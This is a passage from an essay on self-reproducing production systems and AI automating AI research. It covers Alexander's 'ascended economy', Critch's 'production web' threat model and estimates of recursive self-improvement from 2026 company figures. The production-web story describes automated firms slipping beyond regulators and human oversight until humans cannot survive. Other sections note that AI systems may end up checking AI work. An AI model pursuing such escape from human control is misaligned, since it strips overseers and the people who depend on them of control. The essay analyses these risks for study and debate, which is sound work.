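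Illich thought that once an industry had passed its second threshold, it made no difference whether individuals, companies or the state owned it. Harry Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, objects that Illich blames industrialism for what Marxists blame on capitalism. Their disagreement is a version of the one between Marx and Engels over factory discipline. Illich and Cleaver each seem partly right about cars. Companies that sold cars and petrol had a strong interest in new roads and suburbs, which supports Cleaver's account of how cities came to depend on them. But a city that took over its car dealers would not shorten anyone's walk to the shops, which supports Illich's point about ownership.

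### The ascended economy

Ellul, Winner and Illich all describe processes that need people to keep them going. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked what would happen if people no longer took part.

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because this is more profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the company begins making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes business sense, but by the end no person's purpose has anything to do with the batteries. Alexander calls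 an economy that has changed in this way "ascended".

He also gives a smaller example, in which one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. This production loop can grow on its own only if it produces a surplus. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Ten robots then yield enough steel for twelve, so the two companies can grow by a fifth in each generation without selling to anyone else. If a robot produced only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink unless somebody outside paid to keep it going.

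Alexander doubted his own idea and said he did not expect the future to look like his story. The first companies must sell to people, later ones sell to companies that sell to people, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He thought such loops could form by accident, though, and that purposes might drift along a very long chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred suppliers kept 99% of the purpose passed to it, and the errors never cancelled out, about 37% of the original purpose would be left. As a small example of an accident, he mentioned two pricing programs that raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. Presumably nobody bought the book at that price, so the example is also evidence that such loops can be harmless.

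### Critch's production web

Alexander's doubt was about why anyone would build an economy without people in it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, who credits Alexander, gives competition as the reason. His story of the "production web" begins with an ordinary business product and goes roughly as follows:

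1. Competing technology firms sell "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flow, work and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their jobs, including settling conflicts between staff.
2. Companies that automate their management negotiate and deliver faster. Those that don't begin to fall behind, so they automate too.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from companies outside the group.
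4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who get generous payments for leaving.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm.
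6. People eventually realise that the companies are not preserving what humans need to live. By then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run down until nobody can survive.

The fourth step is a production loop, since the management software helps run the company that improves it. In the third step, Critch assumes the closure of a whole group of industries without arguing for it. The last few per cent of closure could be the hardest to achieve, as they were in NASA's plans for a lunar factory. If the web still had to buy its best chips from a company that people controlled, that company could demand a good deal in return.

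Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance.

He uses these variations to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it keeps going when somebody interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and any of them may walk in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

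Critch thinks a process like this probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, whatever caused the cold. In the production web, the control loop is competition. When a company slows down to consult people, customers and investors move to a faster one, whether the delay came from its managers, its engineers or its bank. If somebody persuades one company to keep its human managers, that company loses customers and investors in the same way.

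Another of his stories shows why putting a person in the loop may not help. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. In one version the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers watch the screens, under public instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A malfunction causes a war in both versions. The officers don't prevent it because their governments have already made the decision for them.

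Critch declines to call the process itself an agent because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want a definition, he offers a rough one, under which a process running on several agents counts as an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. Avoiding the label seems right, because the explanation is complete without it. Once we know why customers leave a slow company, saying that "the market wants speed" adds nothing, and it may lead readers to look for someone to negotiate with.

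Whether people focus on agents or on the process also affects what they try to do about the problem. Someone who thinks only about agents would try to give every company and AI system a strong preference for human survival, while someone who thinks about the process would try to reduce competitive pressure or find ways for companies to cooperate. Critch wants both, and he adds that some robust processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which regulators compete to offer better safety rules. A commenter on the essay argued that the largest dangers from AI come from agents and that the essay distracts from them. Both dangers could be real, and the absence of one would not make the other less serious. Later writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society, have made arguments similar to Critch's.

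### The argument in four premises

The claim that such a process can subordinate everyone in it depends on four premises:

1. Under competition, people who use more productive methods gain resources.
2. People who refuse those methods lose influence over what happens next.
3. People who adopt them adjust their aims to suit the methods.
4. Nobody can leave alone without unacceptable loss.

If all four are true, the process can continue even though most people in it would prefer something else. Each is true only in some places.

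**More productive methods win resources.** The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker would ask who decides what counts as productive. Their 1984 paper founded the social construction of technology, an approach that explains a design's success by the groups that accepted it. In their best-known case, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it was dangerous. No measurement could have settled for both groups whether it was a good machine. The low safety bicycle won only after a long period in which different groups wanted different things.

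The same history also includes a case that supports the premise. Racing cyclists laughed at the air-filled tyre, which its makers offered as a cure for vibration, until riders who used it started winning. After that, a racer who preferred solid tyres had to give them up or lose. Pinch and Bijker are right that people chose to care about speed, but once a contest has a fixed measure, such as race times or profit, a competitor can't change it by disagreeing with it. Winner later complained that such studies focus on the groups who took part in a design and pay too little attention to those who had no voice in it, or to what happened to people afterwards.

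Another objection, raised by a reviewer who admired Critch's essay, is that real economies are less efficient than the premise assumes. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may reject a method they dislike. The premise is plausible when a method's advantage is large but doubtful when it is small. Suppose adopters start with 10% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while refusers grow by 2%. The adopters will have just over half of the economy after thirty years and 83% after fifty. If they grow by 3% instead, they will have only about 15% after fifty years, and much else may change in that time.

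**Refusers lose influence.** In the first of those calculations, the refusers are about 2.7 times as rich after fifty years as at the start, but their share of total wealth has fallen. That matters when people bid against one another for land or chips, but less when they vote.

In *Transforming Technology*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2002) gives a reason to think that people without market power can still shape technology. He argues that the technical standards engineers work to, which he calls technical codes, already contain social choices, and that people can reopen these choices because people made them. Elsewhere he gives the example of steamboat boilers in the United States. Explosions killed or injured thousands of people between 1816, when someone first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress passed an effective law. Shipowners had complained of the cost, but passengers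 had influence because they had votes. After the law passed, engineers treated safety as part of what a boiler was, and nobody thought of it as a sacrifice of efficiency.

Critch's version with the competing countries works as a reply to this, though he didn't write it as one. Congress could regulate every American steamboat, and an owner on the Mississippi couldn't easily move his business to a country with weaker rules. Software companies can move much more easily. The boiler law also took thirty-six years even though the victims were so visible, which is discouraging. Feenberg's case shows that refusers can impose their standard where one authority covers all the competitors, so the premise is strongest where there is no such authority.

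**Adopters adjust their aims.** Feenberg's best counterexample is the Minitel, which people adapted to suit their own ends. The French telephone authority gave this small terminal to millions of households in the 1980s, expecting people to use it to look up telephone numbers and other information. Users soon also began sending messages to one another in large numbers, often to flirt with strangers.

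The Minitel was an easy case, however, because the authority charged for most services by the minute and had no reason to stop flirting that earned it money. Winner's distinction between use and utilization also applies. Someone who uses a technology in Winner's full sense helps decide its purpose, design it and run it, while most people only enjoy the end product. Users who have some control over the equipment, as the French did, are less likely to give up their own aims than students facing an examination they cannot alter.

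This premise can also come true without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a company has twenty managers, and ten of them care about things the software doesn't measure. If those ten get worse scores and the company replaces them with people who care only about the scores, its aims have changed although no individual's have. Refuting the premise would therefore require showing both that people resist reverse adaptation and that those who resist keep their jobs.

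Many people distrust the premise that nobody can leave the process on their own, because it is so convenient for the companies that profit. Companies can excuse almost anything by saying, "If we don't do it, somebody else will." Margaryan similarly complained that describing machines as rivals draws attention away from the people who own them.

Winner gives the example of a group of captured German physicists who learned of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. One of them, Otto Hahn, had discovered nuclear fission, and the others were afraid he might harm himself. Werner Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, because somebody else would have discovered fission within a few years if Hahn had not. Heisenberg had worked on Germany's own uranium project, so he had reasons to find this comforting. It is also a bad argument about responsibility, because someone who drives a getaway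 car is guilty even if nine other people could have driven it.

The charge of convenience is fair, but a company may benefit from saying that it is trapped and still be trapped. One test is whether it would support a rule that bound it and all its rivals equally. A company that regrets being in the race should welcome such a rule, while one that is happy there has a reason to oppose it. This test is imperfect, since large companies sometimes support regulation because smaller ones can't afford to comply, but it is better than relying on what companies say about themselves.

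Suppose two companies each earn 10 million dollars a year with human managers. If only one automates management, it earns 14 million and the other earns 4 million. If both automate, prices fall and each earns 8 million. Each company earns more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and earn 2 million less than if neither had. An agreement not to automate would need enforcement, because each company could gain by breaking it.

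A town that depends on cars may be different. One person who gives up driving has to walk four miles to the supermarket. If three thousand people gave it up together, a grocer might open nearby and a bus might run every ten minutes, and many of them would not want to go back to driving. They would need help to stop at the same time, but much less policing afterwards. Illich's cars partly fit this pattern, but Critch's companies would mostly need continued policing, which is one reason to expect the production web to be harder to escape.

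People have occasionally managed to leave together. In 1974 an international group of molecular biologists stopped part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. Winner called it the first such moratorium in memory and noted that it was brief, since the scientists soon decided that existing safeguards were adequate. He took this as a sign of how hard it is to stop, but it could equally show that the pause worked as intended, because the scientists used it to consider the risks before going on. In either case they stopped as a group, so their example is compatible with the premise but counts against the view that stopping is impossible.

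### Cars and yeast

None of the four premises mentions self-reproduction. Examples of all four combinations of subordination and self-reproduction are easy to find:

| | Does not reproduce itself | Reproduces itself |
|---|---|---|
| **People can leave** | A hammer | Baker's yeast |
| **People cannot leave at acceptable cost** | Cars in a city designed around them | Grain farming in a crowded country |

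Cars do not make cars, though lorries carry parts to car factories, so the motor industry contains some production loops. These loops are not what ties people in Los Angeles to driving. People there need cars to reach distant shops, which would be just as far away if every car in the city were imported from Japan.

Baker's yeast, like the sourdough starter, multiplies without forcing the baker to keep baking. If a strain multiplied twice as fast, the bread would rise sooner, and the baker would be just as free to close the shop. A loan or a lack of other work could force the baker to stay open, and either would do the same to someone who sold shoes.

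Grain farming reproduces itself, and people depend on it. Farmers keep part of each harvest as seed for the next, and a field of wheat can feed far more people than hunting and gathering on the same land. Once a population has grown to the size wheat can support, most of it would starve if everyone went back to foraging. Self-reproduction helped cause this subordination, because plentiful seed made the larger population possible, but people also had to come to rely on the harvest.

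The production web would bind people much as wheat does, except that wheat still needs farmers, who can therefore bargain over it or refuse to sow. In Critch's story, the web needs people less as its closure rises, while people need its food and housing more. Either change alone would be much less serious. An automated factory on the Moon that made all its own parts would not need people, but if nobody depended on its products, people could ignore it or switch it off.

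## How far AI takes part in making AI

The AI industry in late 2026 still depends heavily on people, unlike the production web at the end of Critch's story, which needs nothing from them. But the industry depends on people less than it did a year earlier, and the leading companies have begun to publish figures on the change.

Part of the public disagreement is about words. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, keeps "recursive self-improvement" for AI development that needs no human intervention. OpenAI uses the term more broadly in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), for the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. On OpenAI's definition it has begun, and on AISI's it has not. They don't seem to disagree about the facts, since OpenAI has also written that "Fully autonomous RSI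 is not happening today", in a post that Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes. (RSI is the usual abbreviation.)

### What goes into a new model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes at least eight things to make:

| Input | What people supply | What AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, equipment and most of the design | Some design work |
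| Power | Power stations, grid connections, permits | Almost nothing |
| Money | Investment and customers' payments | The service that customers pay for |
| Data | Original writing, expert answers, records of real use | Practice problems and examples, mostly in subjects where answers are easy to check |
| Code | Instructions, review, repairs | Most new lines at several laboratories |
| Experiments | The choice of what to test and what to make of it | Much of the setting up, monitoring and debugging |
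| Research aims | Nearly all of them | Ideas in some projects |
| Evaluation | The final judgement, and decisions to scale up or release | Many of the tests and first readings of the results |

Chips, power and money come almost entirely from outside the laboratory. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. It could grow so fast because factories already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, were able to switch to AI chips. Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much.

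AI helps to fund its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which the company spends on computing that helps to make a better model. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual firms. The loop still depends on people, because customers have to choose to pay and somebody has to build the chip plants that the money goes to.

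AI can produce some of its own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can write a large number of mathematics problems, attempt them, and pass on only the answers that check out, which engineers then use to train the next model. Companies also build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which a model can practise a task billions of times and collect points for doing it well. Both methods need a quick and reliable way to check the model's work. Engineers can check a program by running tests, but they can't find out in a few seconds whether a business plan was wise. Even the optimists in Transformer's account expect to need some human data or real-world use to confirm that a new way of learning works.

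### Lines, tasks and hours

AI's share of the work has risen most visibly in code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code its engineers merged into their shared programs in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note that several frontier laboratories attribute most of their new code to AI.

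It is hard to infer how much AI speeds up work from the share of code it writes. An engineer might spend a fifth of her day typing code and the rest deciding what to write, reading results and talking to colleagues. If Claude takes over all the typing, its share of the code is 100%, but she works only 1.25 times as fast. On another team, the engineers might write as much code as before while Claude writes four times that amount. Claude's share is then only 80%, but the team produces five times as much code, some of which it may not need.

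Anthropic also publishes an index that rates research tasks instead of lines of code. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the tasks, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of the work under human supervision. AISI's directors drew on these figures in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to Inc. Russia's report on the letter, AI had a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work.

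The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the percentage depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If Claude leads twenty small jobs in a project and a person makes one decision, Claude leads 95% of the tasks, even if the decision matters more than the twenty jobs combined.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so an agent that finishes a three-day task one time in ten would arguably meet it. OpenAI's success rates are therefore more informative than the label "research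 intern".

The company estimates that in October, agents completed without help 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

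A 35% success rate still leaves people plenty to do. Suppose a three-day task has four stages of this length, which an agent must complete in order. If its chance of success is the same at each stage and the stages are independent, it will complete all four unaided about 1.5% of the time. This estimate is too low, because an agent can notice a mistake and try again, but it helps explain why researchers step in so often. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's announcement needed at least one human intervention.

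Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's most widely quoted figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Inc. Russia reports that the figure began the year at about half a workday per researcher and later reached nearly six. But The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI is measuring how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. An agent that retries a broken test all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better way to train a model.

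The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. This is a more relevant measure, but eWeek notes that the company's computing capacity had grown substantially too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an explosion of AI progress is near, uses OpenAI's September data to argue that real research is much harder than the usual tests. He notes that OpenAI's agents reached 80% unaided success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was no better than the seven-month average. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, had put the equivalent task length for one leading model at three hours on METR's own coding tasks.

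Naam's point about tests still looks right, but the November figures make it harder to argue that agents weren't getting better at research. The two sets of figures may be compatible, since one uses an 80% reliability threshold and the other counts successes on longer tasks. Any such trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

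### Two unpublished papers

Success rates on assigned tasks don't show whether an agent could take a research question and answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in July with "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

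The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. The main agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

In this design, an agent can't have memorised the answer because nobody has published it, and the graders had already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to avoid the weaknesses of the two common alternatives. Automatically scored tests leave out open-ended research, and anonymous peer review is overstretched and depends partly on luck.

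The result comes from only two papers, and the graders may have undervalued an approach that differed from their own. Companies have also released stronger models since. It would be wrong to treat the result as a rate, but it agrees with OpenAI's figures on one point, that agents are much better at doing research engineering than at working out what would answer the question.

### Choosing the question and judging the answer

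OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research proposed by the research organisation Epoch AI. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展* (龙, 2026) lists them as deciding what to do, designing a study, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating findings. Agents did more of every kind of work between January and August. Research and infrastructure code grew most, by about 198,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day for each researcher. Technical help and review grew by 159,000, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by 133,000. Deciding what to do, and whether to continue or stop, remained a very small part of the total.

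Token counts are a poor measure of decisions. "Stop this run" takes three words, while the program it stops may take ten thousand lines. High-level planning would account for few tokens even if agents did most of it.

Reports from people close to the work are better evidence. OpenAI's September post says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. AISI describes the industry in much the same way. Sarma and colleagues conclude that "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors".

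Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* objects that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, and Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show whether AI affects what goes into the next model or only how quickly people can build it.

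The distinction between setting an aim and carrying it out is also becoming less clear. AISI notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. Suppose a researcher asks for a cheaper way to train a model, and an agent returns five proposals it has already tried. The researcher set the aim and chooses the direction, but she chooses from the agent's list and may never learn which options it left out.

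If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, according to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter. A mistake those systems miss could then affect later models, much as an error in the description that von Neumann's automaton passes on could affect later copies.

### When the loop speeds up

Even if AI did all of this work, progress might not speed up. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

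A simple model shows what it depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Let *R* be all the research that anyone has done so far, and suppose that

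*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Doubling the total amount of research multiplies efficiency by 2 if *r* is 1, by about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7, and by about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2.

Now suppose AI does all new research, at a rate proportional to *A*. This is plausible if better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. Then:

1. To double *A*, the total *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
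2. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. AI also does research twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last.

For *r* = 1.2 this ratio is about 0.89, so progress speeds up. For *r* = 1 it is exactly 1, and for *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time is:

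| Doublings of efficiency | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 4.0 years | 5 years | 9.9 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |

AI does all the research in every column, but in the last one progress soon becomes very slow. Full automation is therefore not enough for what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing. With *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. No real process can do that, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the doublings before then.

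The most important omission is computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. If its agents think of 1,000 ideas a month instead of 100, it can still test only 100. The number of experiments it can run would then limit progress, as the fitters limited the machine shop.

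The comparison isn't exact, since better agents may choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. How far good judgement can replace computing power is a main disagreement among experts. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from past changes in prices and spending, but their findings were inconclusive.

The model also treats *r* as constant and efficiency as a single quantity, but AI may help with only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary processes each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them a hundredfold. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model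 designs, which take many resources to test.

The supply of chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year. This growth can make AI progress very fast, but that progress doesn't meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, because it would slow if people stopped building data centres.

### What the estimates imply

One can estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research input have grown. If efficiency has multiplied by *a* each year and research input by *b*, then *r* is log *a* ÷ log *b*.

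Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that can be used to estimate how fast research input is growing. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and chips by a factor of 3.3. An older estimate puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training a model. If researchers count for a third of research input and computing for the rest, research input has grown roughly threefold a year.

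Estimates of efficiency growth differ much more. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate growth of 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimate 3 times. For the whole of model development, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, while a 2026 estimate by Ho is 10 times.

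| Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r*, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| 3 times | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| 10 times | 2.10 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The calculation is rough because it uses the growth in chips across the industry, not the growth in chips for any one laboratory's experiments. The result also depends on what counts as research input. If only staff counted and their number doubled each year, the estimate for threefold growth in efficiency would rise from 1.0 to about 1.6.

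Older studies are less conclusive than they can seem. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. Studies of software by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) also find that progress does not sustain itself when the number of researchers stays fixed. But in the simple model, this is true for any value of *r*, including 1.2. The outcome for AI depends on whether the effective number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

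An *r* above 1 would not be enough either. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller version multiplies *r* by how strongly efficiency raises a model's capabilities and by how strongly those capabilities raise research effort. Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The product of all three has to exceed 1. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 50%, the product would be about 0.7 even with *r* = 1.2, and progress would slow down.

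They then estimate whether acceleration is sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. By a rule of thumb that Naam takes from Epoch, the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests doubles with every five points. Research productivity would also have to double over those five points for acceleration to sustain itself, but at 9% a point it would rise by only about 54%.

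On these figures, the feedback would need to be about two thirds stronger to reach the threshold, whereas Naam calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. The 9% figure depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may misjudge their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

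Others expect AI to automate AI research soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present three lectures in which Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. He expects AI to automate this research as it has already begun to automate mathematics.

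A lot depends on how good that comparison is. A computer can check a formal proof step by step with little computing, while checking a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. One reason to side with Christiano, given in Hyperdimensional's essay, is that much of AI research comes down to software engineering, where models are already strong. The shadow evaluations are some evidence against this, because the agents in them finished the engineering but didn't answer the questions. Newer models could change this result quickly.

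*When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Better data may not settle the disagreement, because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works and the same new result could fit several of their views. For example, a laboratory where agents do 90% of the tasks might be close to a runaway loop, or the last 10% might take up everyone's time.

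Acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the capabilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI helps produce AI needs only the first kind, so models could rapidly get better at making training cheaper while improving much more slowly at, say, running a building site.

### How closed the loop is

Closure depends here on what one counts, as it did with the RepRap printer. For the labour in AI research, the companies' own figures give very different answers:

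| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Hours worked at OpenAI, counting agents' running time | About 85% |
| Cost of labour at OpenAI, with agents at list prices and researchers' pay without shares | About two thirds |
| Research tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic | 26% |
| Research tasks that Claude completes autonomously at Anthropic | None |

The first share follows from nearly six agent workdays for every human workday. The second follows from Inc. Russia's report that, at OpenAI's customer prices, the agents would have cost about twice the researchers' pay in September. OpenAI presumably pays less than those prices to run its own models, so the true share of cost is probably lower. The figure for autonomous tasks comes from Naam's description of Anthropic's chart.

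Of these measures, the share of tasks that Claude leads is probably closest to what most people mean by AI doing research, though by definition a person is still in charge of each of those tasks. Closure in labour is therefore high for writing and running code, moderate for whole tasks, and close to zero for choosing aims.

Closure is also close to zero for materials and energy, because a laboratory's models don't make chips or generate electricity. It would be much higher for a group that also included chipmakers, power companies and mines, but AI does only a small part of that group's work.

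AI helps make AI, but the process still depends mostly on people, who decide what the next model should be and supply nearly everything physical. As with NASA's lunar factory, the overall percentage of inputs AI can supply matters less than which of the remaining inputs would be hardest to replace. Those are probably computing power and research judgement. A laboratory can't quickly get more chips by training a better model, but a better model might well have better judgement.

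OpenAI's November survey asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, but they suggest that losing the agents would hurt a good deal. The researchers would presumably go back to writing most of the code themselves and make slower progress. If the laboratory lost its researchers instead, the agents could probably finish much of the engineering already under way, but the shadow evaluations suggest they would struggle to decide what was worth building next.

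## Who controls the result

A laboratory that would struggle without its researchers has to pay some attention to what they want, but how much influence this gives them depends on what they want to control. One person may decide how to use a technology, another how much of it to produce, and another what its next generation will be like. A farmer has full control over how he uses his tractor, including which field he ploughs, but almost none over production or design. The manufacturer decides how many tractors to build, and its engineers and biggest customers largely decide whether next year's model will need a driver.

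### Licensing the press

English governments tried to control the printing press in all these ways. In 1557 Queen Mary and King Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, binders and booksellers. The charter allowed only the Company's members and people with special royal permission to print in England. The Company's officers could search a printer's premises, seize unlawful books and imprison offenders. This arrangement let the Crown police printing without paying the officers, and it protected members from competitors.

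The Court of Star Chamber later tightened the system. To control use, it required printers to get an official's approval for a text before printing it. To control production, a decree of 1637 allowed only twenty master printers, besides the king's own and those of the universities, and only four type founders. It also forbade joiners to build a press, and smiths to forge the ironwork, without first telling the company who had ordered it. The press itself hardly changed in this period, so the closest equivalent to its next generation was the next generation of printers, which the court also restricted by limiting how many apprentices each master could keep.

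These rules could work because printing was hard to hide. Every run needed a heavy press, a large stock of type and paper, and at least two or three people who knew the trade. An official who wanted to stop a book only had to find one shop, and could then seize the type as well as the books.

The authorities had more trouble controlling a print shop if it moved. In 1588 and 1589 a group of Puritans printed satirical tracts against the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate, and carted their equipment from one sympathiser's house to another. When some type fell off the cart at Warrington, the printer told bystanders it was ammunition. The authorities caught him near Manchester soon afterwards, ten months after the first tract appeared.

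Foreign presses were harder to control. A press at Worms printed William Tyndale's English New Testament in 1526, and merchants smuggled it into England in bales of cloth. According to the chronicler Edward Hall, the bishop of London bought up copies to burn, and Tyndale used the money for a better edition.

Licensing also depended on a government strong enough to enforce it. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, shortly before the civil war, and printers soon ignored the rules. The London bookseller George Thomason collected some 22,000 pamphlets, books and newspapers between 1640 and 1661. An act of 1662 brought back most of the old restrictions, but the House of Commons let it lapse for good in 1695. Members objected mostly on practical grounds, complaining about the Stationers' monopoly, the licensers' fees and the searches of private houses. The government no longer decided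 who could own a press, though it could still prosecute people for what they published. Within ten years several provincial towns had printers.

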